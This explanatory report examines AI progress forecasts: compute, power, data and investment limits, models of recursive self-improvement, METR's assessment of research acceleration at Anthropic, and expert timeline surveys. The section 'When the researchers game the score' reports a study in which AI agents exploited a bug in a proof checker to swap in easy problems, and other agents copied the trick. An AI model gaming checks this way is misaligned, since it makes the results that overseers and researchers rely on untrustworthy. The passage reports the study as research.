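Under the agency's projection, there would not be enough power for chip supply to keep growing at its present rate. Chips become about 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, so if computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, its power use nearly doubles annually. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's present draw at tens of gigawatts. If it was 20 GW at the start of 2026, it would reach about 290 GW four years later at that rate. The agency's projection implies about 64 GW, enough for computing capacity to grow only 1.7-fold a year.

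The two trends can't both continue. The agency's projection may be too low, because it assumes that present policies continue, while companies have strong reasons to find power elsewhere. Developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI calculated that paying for all the necessary power would add only about 40 per cent to the cost of the chips in 2030. Delays are a bigger problem than money. New American power plants had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten. The agency also reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and it doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. Computing capacity will probably grow at a rate between the two, which would mean a slowdown before 2030.

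### Running out of text

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and a common rule for using compute efficiently is to have 20 tokens for each weight. Substituting N = D/20 gives

compute = 0.3 × D²

Compute grows with the square of the amount of training text, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times as much text. The rule gives about 56 trillion tokens for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's and about 820 trillion for one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, which would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, training would reach this "data wall" around 2029.

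Good text could run out sooner. One well-known filter discards about 85 per cent of web text. If 100 trillion tokens are worth keeping, one pass through them would support a training run only about three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Developers can train on good text several times, though each pass improves the model less. They can also add images and video, which might triple the supply, but nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's reasoning. These uncertainties make the range for data so wide.

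Developers can also have models write new training material, called synthetic data. A model produces many answers, a checker discards the bad ones, and the next model is trained on the rest. Letting the first model reason at length improves its answers but takes more compute. Epoch AI calculated that generating enough good material would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. When compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so if synthetic data worked in every domain, running out of human text would delay progress by about half a year.

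Training models on their own output works best where that output is easy to check. Without checking, models can stagnate or get worse, which researchers call model collapse. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can largely replace new text. *Slowdown After 2028*, which predicts that natural text will run out around the end of the decade, points to signs that current reinforcement learning methods mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Even if that is right, those abilities were enough to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But a shortage of text would matter much more in law or diplomacy, and it could widen the gap between AI performance on checkable and open-ended work.

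The formula also shows why latency is still far from limiting training runs. A model must finish one batch of data before it starts the next. Splitting 820 trillion tokens into batches of 60 million gives about 14 million batches, which leaves 1.7 seconds per batch in a nine-month run. Epoch AI found that existing hardware could handle runs at least 15 times larger before latency became the limit.

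### Money

Investment could be the first input to stop growing. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, so 20 million would cost $1 trillion at the same price. If computing power per dollar kept improving 1.5-fold a year, the cost would fall to about $200 billion after four years.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $10 trillion a year, which no company could raise. Even 2.5-fold annual growth would bring it to about $1.6 trillion a year.

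The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of their earnings. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth increasingly depends on lenders. The Bank of England warned in November that this borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one company more likely to spread. It also thought some share prices still looked stretched and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

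Those profits could be enormous. The world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so Epoch AI argued that investing trillions would make sense if AI could do much of their work. But lenders have to believe that AI will do this work before it does. Epoch AI still thought in its 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, that growth would probably continue. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why growth might not. A crash would leave existing chips intact, though, and whoever bought a bankrupt company's data centre could keep training models in it, probably at a lower price.

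### What happens if investment stops growing

Better algorithms would also continue to help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year by multiplying three factors: 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from better algorithms. The exact product is 11.25, which they round down. Four years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10,000. If spending stayed level, the yearly factor would be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and effective compute would grow about 410-fold in four years.

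| What keeps growing | Yearly factor | After 4 years | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware, investment and algorithms** | 10 | 10,000 | 4 years |
| **Hardware and algorithms, with investment up 1.5-fold a year** | 6.75 | 2,100 | 4.8 years |
| **Hardware and algorithms only** | 4.5 | 410 | 6.1 years |
| **Algorithms only** | 3 | 81 | 8.4 years |

The last column is a better guide to the delay than the raw factors of 410 and 10,000, because scaling laws work in tenfold steps. A factor of 410 is 2.6 of these steps and 10,000 is four, so progress would continue at about 65 per cent of its former speed. If investment stopped growing at the end of 2030, a milestone due in 2029 would not be delayed, but one otherwise due at the end of 2034 would arrive in early 2037.

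*Slowdown After 2028* gives a much more pessimistic forecast, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Raw compute would take about that long to match its growth over those six years if only hardware improved. If algorithms also keep improving at their present rate, the time falls to about ten years.

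This more hopeful calculation assumes that algorithms will keep improving at their present rate, which they might not. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and they would have less new compute for them. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from a factor of 3 to 1.7, which is half the speed on a logarithmic scale, four years without growth in investment would give a factor of only 46. But Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, and at that rate the same four years would give a factor of about 6,600. The uncertainty about algorithms is therefore larger than the effect of freezing investment.

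### Is powerful AI more likely before 2030 than just after?

If growth in inputs slows around 2030, powerful AI is more likely to arrive in the years before the slowdown than in the years just after it. This assumes that AI becomes powerful at some unknown amount of effective compute. Developers will pass more of the possible amounts each year while inputs are growing quickly than they will afterwards. *Slowdown After 2028* concludes that if AI has not reached the crucial thresholds by the time of the slowdown, it might take decades to do so.

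Whether the argument works depends on where the threshold might be. Measured in tenfold steps from the end of 2026, effective compute would rise by four steps by the end of 2030. If investment then stopped growing, it would rise by another 2.6 by the end of 2034. Treating every distance within a range as equally likely gives these chances:

| Possible distance to powerful AI | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance in 2031–2034 |
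|---|---|---|
| **0 to 6 steps** | 67% | 33% |
| **0 to 12 steps** | 33% | 22% |
| **5 to 8 steps** | 0% | 54% |

The earlier period is more likely in the first two rows, but not in the third. Someone with good reason to think that powerful AI needs at least 100,000 times today's effective compute can accept the whole argument about the slowdown and still not expect powerful AI before 2031. The second row also has a 45 per cent chance of arrival after 2034, so a peak before 2030 doesn't make arrival by 2030 likely overall.

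The slowdown may not come exactly in 2030. Chips that companies order in 2029 could go into a data centre in 2030 and produce a finished model in 2031, which would extend the fast period for models by a year. Growth could also slow gradually from 2027 or 2028, as the figures for chips and power suggest, rather than drop sharply in 2030. And if powerful AI still requires a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, finding it depends more on researchers than on new compute, and researchers would still be working after investment levelled off.

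The argument therefore holds for people who are very unsure how much compute powerful AI needs, but its effect is modest. In the second row, the chance of arrival falls from about 8 per cent a year until the end of 2030 to between 5 and 6 per cent a year over the next four years.

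## Will AI that does AI research speed up progress?

A shortage of chips, power or money would delay progress less if AI could find better algorithms faster than people do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from AI that helps people build its successor to AI that does the whole job.

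Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI can improve later AI. It can write better code and designs, including chip designs. It can produce data that help train the next system, as AlphaZero's searches did. And groups of AI agents can specialise, which frees resources for larger groups, though today's agents gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. DeepMind's safety team assume only that this feedback loop could plausibly accelerate progress.

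### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Shah and colleagues borrow a model from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

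The returns to research are r = λ/β. If research input doubles and stays at that level, efficiency can double r times before growth falls back to its old rate.

At present much of the input comes from people, whom a company can't copy. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. The input then rises with the software's efficiency, so I = cA, and substituting this into the first equation gives

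dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the exponent of A is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If it is higher, each doubling takes less time than the one before. That happens when λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research input, which is then enough for more than one further doubling.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the model gives these times in months:

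| | λ = 0.83, β = 1 (r = 0.83) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 1, β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First doubling** | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Second doubling** | 13.5 | 12 | 10.4 |
| **Tenth doubling** | 35 | 12 | 3.4 |
| **First 10 doublings together** | 216 | 120 | 70 |
| **First 20 doublings together** | 917 | 240 | 87 |

With r at 0.83, each doubling takes 12.5 per cent longer than the last. Progress never stops, but the second ten doublings take more than half a century. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and all the doublings together take no more than about 93 months (12/(1 − 0.871)). Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency in month 93. Nobody expects that, because something the model leaves out would slow the process first. Growth before that point could still be enormous.

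### What researchers know about r

Good data on r are scarce. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, the forecaster with long timelines, and two co-authors. The study's best data, on computer chess, gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is 1.1 standard errors below 1, which leaves roughly a 13 per cent chance that the true value is above 1, if the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

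These estimates support only DeepMind's word "plausible". They also come from fields unlike large language model training. A chess programmer can test an idea with little computing power by having two versions of an engine play thousands of fast games, whereas testing an idea about training a leading model may require a great many chips.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the model. The model holds the stock of chips fixed, which makes it too pessimistic while companies are buying more. It also treats thinking as the only input to research and ignores experiments, which makes it too optimistic.

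Ord adds that, since A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence, with ever more researchers who are no cleverer than the first ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited computation might not make current kinds of AI good at work whose results can't be reliably scored. In that case, a runaway loop could leave AI far ahead of people in mathematics but still behind them in diplomacy.

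### The time needed for one research cycle

The infinite result in month 93 depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in steps, since a company has to design, train and test each model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a fixed date.

If each cycle of AI improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because the improvements may get bigger each time.

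For example, if r is 1.25 and every doubling needs one new model, which takes at least three months to develop, the first ten doublings still take 70 months. Each doubling after that takes three months. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite, but it still grows quickly. By month 93, when it would reach infinity in the continuous model, it has doubled 17 times, for a 130,000-fold improvement.

Even if each research cycle is shorter than the last, the total time may still grow without limit. If the cycles last 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the nth lasting 12/n months, the first ten take 35 months and the first thousand take 90, but there is no date by which infinitely many are complete. But if each cycle takes half as long as the last, the total is finite. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years, then, running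 on the faster machines, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, with all the doublings finished within four years.

Ord doubts that real cycles can shrink like that. Some take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over from people and shortens the cycle, then continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally level off at some limit.

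Ord writes r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is. Economists' models use that threshold as the test for an explosion, but the test is less informative than it seems. If some measure of AI's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would reach about 310 times its starting level after a year, yet it would never reach infinity. Nobody can tell from a short run of measurements how a loop will behave later, because returns may strengthen or weaken. Ord therefore suggests that regulators might require companies to report how long their research cycles take.

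Using AI to speed up AI research could be unsafe even if progress didn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress at today's pace would take only a year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

For a long time, most evidence about AI's effect on research came from users' impressions, which can be badly wrong. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2025) found that developers took 19 per cent longer to complete software tasks when they could use AI, even though they thought it was speeding them up. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but there is still reason to distrust users' impressions. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about research automation from a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before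 it could do all of it.

Anthropic later gave METR much closer access, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw performance data for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems.

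METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main published measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even 1.4 would be a substantial change in a single year, but 1.1 would hardly be noticeable.

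METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and 80 per cent of the extra speed comes from AI, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

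METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the stated grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but it adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published index scores support the claim that progress has sped up, but the claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on trusting METR's judgement, because outsiders can't check the most important evidence.

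### What Anthropic said about its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

The company's statements moved towards that threshold over three months. In August, its public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In its *Review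 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its position in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and in a second amendment on 10 November it announced that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible,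 since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But a company's forecast of its own progress adds little independent evidence to METR's measurements, especially when investors are reading it.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, works through the reasons:

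1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each contributes half and compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Suppose that the two are equally important and that research speed is proportional to √(labour × experiments). With the same experiments, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
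3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the present requirement is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to Cotra's tenfold figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula and the 2025 trial showed how unreliable self-reports can be. If both figures are about right, the limits on research are severe, because ten times the labour has only doubled the rate of progress.

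Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, starts from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If writing code used to take half of researchers' time and AI sped up nothing else, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much. The eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI has also sped up other work or that much of the extra code has little value. Kwa thinks individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive, but that overall progress has sped up less because it also depends on compute. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

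### Can fast thinkers get round slow experiments?

Most ideas for improving AI don't work, and researchers often find out only by training a model. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the training run. A company with a million AI researchers would also have to ration its chips among a million proposals. Genewein and colleagues accept that even purely digital researchers must run larger and larger experiments and wait for them to finish. For the same reason, Erdil doubts that progress would keep accelerating.

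If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, and the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles labour but raises research input only by a factor of √2. The exponent of A then falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + λ/2 − β, so the loop speeds up only if r is above 2 instead of 1.

| | Change in doubling time if only thinking matters | Change if experiments matter equally and stay fixed |
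|---|---|---|
| **λ = 0.83, β = 1 (r = 0.83)** | 12.5% longer each time | 50% longer each time |
| **λ = 1, β = 0.8 (r = 1.25)** | 13% shorter each time | 23% longer each time |

A value of r that produces an explosion in DeepMind's simple model produces a slowdown when experiments are taken into account. If no amount of thought could replace an experiment, extra labour would eventually add nothing.

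Defenders of a fast loop reply, among other things, that companies keep buying chips, so the number of experiments can grow. But if experiments limit the speed of research and depend on the supply of chips, that speed can't grow faster than the supply for long. This reply supports continued rapid progress better than it supports an explosion.

More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of A lets a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both parts of the formula grow with A and the condition returns to r above 1. This is probably true of small experiments but less true of tests at the largest scale, because that scale keeps rising and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. How far the results of small experiments carry over to large models may therefore matter as much as r.

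Better researchers can also learn more from each experiment. They can choose ideas more carefully, find bugs before an expensive run begins and stop a failing run early. If nine experiments in ten are wasted today, a team that avoided all the waste would get ten times as much from the same chips, but it could make that gain only once.

The number of artificial researchers can also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, a standard example of research getting harder. Training those people took decades. A company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking chips away from other work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it could do so at the original cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues think it would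 be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. They are right, but even a large effect might not keep growing indefinitely.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, and no strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz. This counts against the idea that experiments are already a hard limit. It is much weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029, when AI may have taken over most of the thinking, so waiting for experiments would make up a larger share of the work.

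### When the researchers game the score

The evaluation problem affects automated research too, because each generation of AI may build on a trick that fooled the test.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivially easy one. Others learned of the trick and used it on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the study think such objectors could have contained it if the system had let them impose sanctions or call in the experimenters.

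The problem is likely to be worse in work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as choosing which large experiment to run. Human researchers may remain a bottleneck there for some time, even if AI writes nearly all the code.

### What the acceleration does to the 2030 date

The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that r is above 1, because progress would speed up under almost any value of r while AI was taking over work from people. If r is below 1, the acceleration fades once little human work is left to replace. DeepMind's equation for automated research describes what happens after that point, which Anthropic has not reached. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would bring superintelligence within a year, but one year of data can't establish that the acceleration will compound.

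In 1959, Good guessed that no machine would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so the transition would be short and come with very little warning. But AI became useful to researchers while people were still doing much of the work, and outsiders have been able to measure the early stages. A rapid loop would still fit DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, which allows fast progress when research effort grows fast, as it would with automated research.

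Forecasters should also avoid counting the acceleration twice. METR's recent time horizons already reflect any help AI gave its developers over the past year, so only a further change in speed would move the dates projected from them. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a horizon of one working year in October 2028. If each doubling took 13 per cent less time than the last, the date would be March 2028, and if each took 12.5 per cent longer, it would be June 2029. The date would fall after 2030 only if each doubling took about 30 per cent longer than the one before.

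## What AI forecasts are worth and how to plan with them

Besides extending METR's time horizons, forecasters have predicted when powerful AI will arrive by estimating how much computation a brain does, looking at how long other ambitious research goals took, and surveying thousands of researchers. Their dates run from 2027 to the next century. Most of the recent forecasts of AI's test scores were too low, while forecasts about jobs and economic growth did better. However poor the forecasts are, anyone who has to prepare for powerful AI must still act on some estimate of its probability.

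### Dates from brains and base rates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology as a guide to how much computation the training might need. Her lowest estimate was the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs by the age of 32, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, covered the operations performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. She spread her probability over these and several figures in between, then projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets to estimate when each amount would become affordable. Her median date was 2052. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI good at programming could speed up the remaining research.

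Compute estimates that differ by 17 powers of ten don't narrow down the date much. Training GPT-6 Astra took more than 900 times the lowest estimate, a childhood's worth of brain computation, so that amount is not enough with today's methods. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, training would pass even the highest estimate around 2040, though investment is unlikely to grow that fast for that long.

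Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, deliberately ignored how AI works. In a 2021 report he treated AGI as one of a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, such as other ambitious research goals and famous mathematical conjectures. From these he judged that a goal like AGI has about a 1 in 300 chance of success in its first year of serious effort. Each year of failure then lowers the estimate a little. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

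1 / (300 + n)

Researchers began work on AI in earnest in 1956, so n was 64 in 2020, and the chance for the next year was 1 in 364. Over the 16 years to 2036 that comes to about 4 per cent. Davidson then counted research effort and computation instead of calendar years. Both have grown quickly, which raised his central estimate to 8 per cent.

This is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but it doesn't account for what models can do. It also assumes the future resembles the past. Mathematicians used to settle famous conjectures at a slow and fairly steady rate, until AI helped settle dozens in six months.

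### Asking the researchers

The longest-running series of surveys asks AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, conducted in 2023 after the 2022 survey and the release of ChatGPT. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading conferences and journals, and their combined forecast moved the date 13 years earlier, to 2047.

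Those dates are less reliable than they look. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task can surely do every job, so the same researchers gave answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question. People also change their answers over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

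The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must draw a smooth curve through each set of three points and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90, 60, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the average is 37 per cent and the median is 20 per cent, and either could fairly be the headline figure.

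AI Impacts, the group behind the series, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. It asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median answer.

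### What "2050" means in the LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert's date for AGI is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047. These dates do not necessarily contradict DeepMind, because the survey question had two unusual features.

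One is a condition. The panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the median only if it does. Multiplying the two answers gives rough overall chances:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| **2039** | 25% | 20% |
| **2050** | 50% | 40% |
| **2065** | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s, which makes the panel more sceptical than its headline date suggests.

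The other feature is a very strict definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. DeepMind's definition sets a higher percentile but applies it to most of a wide range of tasks, whereas a system fails LEAP's if it falls short in a single occupation. A system better than 99 in 100 lawyers, programmers and chemists would not count if it beat only 80 in 100 interpreters. A system that cost ten times as much as a person would not count either, although a company could still run it and it could still be dangerous.

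So a panellist could answer 2050 and also find Exceptional AGI by 2030 plausible. But the definition probably doesn't explain the whole 20-year difference, because the panel also expected slower progress on tests that don't depend on it.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story in which a fictional company automates its own programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had pushed their date back by several years. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several of these articles compared the most likely year in an old forecast with the median year in a new one.

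The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent. If someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028, 10 in 2029, 8 in 2030 and 50 later or never, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2030. When the AI 2027 scenario appeared, its authors' mode was 2027 and their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning that the chance of progress at least that quick was about one in five.

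The project has published past median AGI forecasts for two of the authors. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than DeepMind's.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 2029 | 2060 |
| **January 2024** | 2027 | 2038 |
| **April 2025 (*AI 2027* published)** | 2028 | 2031 |
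| **November 2025** | 2030 | 2035 |
| **January 2026** | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| **April 2026** | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, both men moved their dates two to four years later, partly because of a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. The dates then moved earlier again, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons.

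The detailed model has 33 parameters, and some of them are little better than guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing just one, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but it can still be wrong about whatever it leaves out.

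By August the AI Futures Project was relying less on time horizons and more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that a company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give up AI once uplift reached 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. If true uplift in August was only 1.2, the growth needed is from 0.2 to 19, and the date becomes May 2029. Even a large error in present uplift therefore shifts the date by only a year, and the doubling time matters more.

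Forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and revenue gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

They also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario reaches automated coding 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, automated coding would take 1.75/0.75 = 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027.

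The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent score came mostly from benchmarks and data-centre construction. Uplift, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17 per cent of the prediction by its authors' own estimate. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, a measure of real usefulness, has since exceeded the scenario's forecast. But revenue can also rise through marketing and easy credit, so it doesn't replace a direct measure of uplift.

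METR's November report on Anthropic then provided evidence of the opposite error, that the model's forecasts were too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

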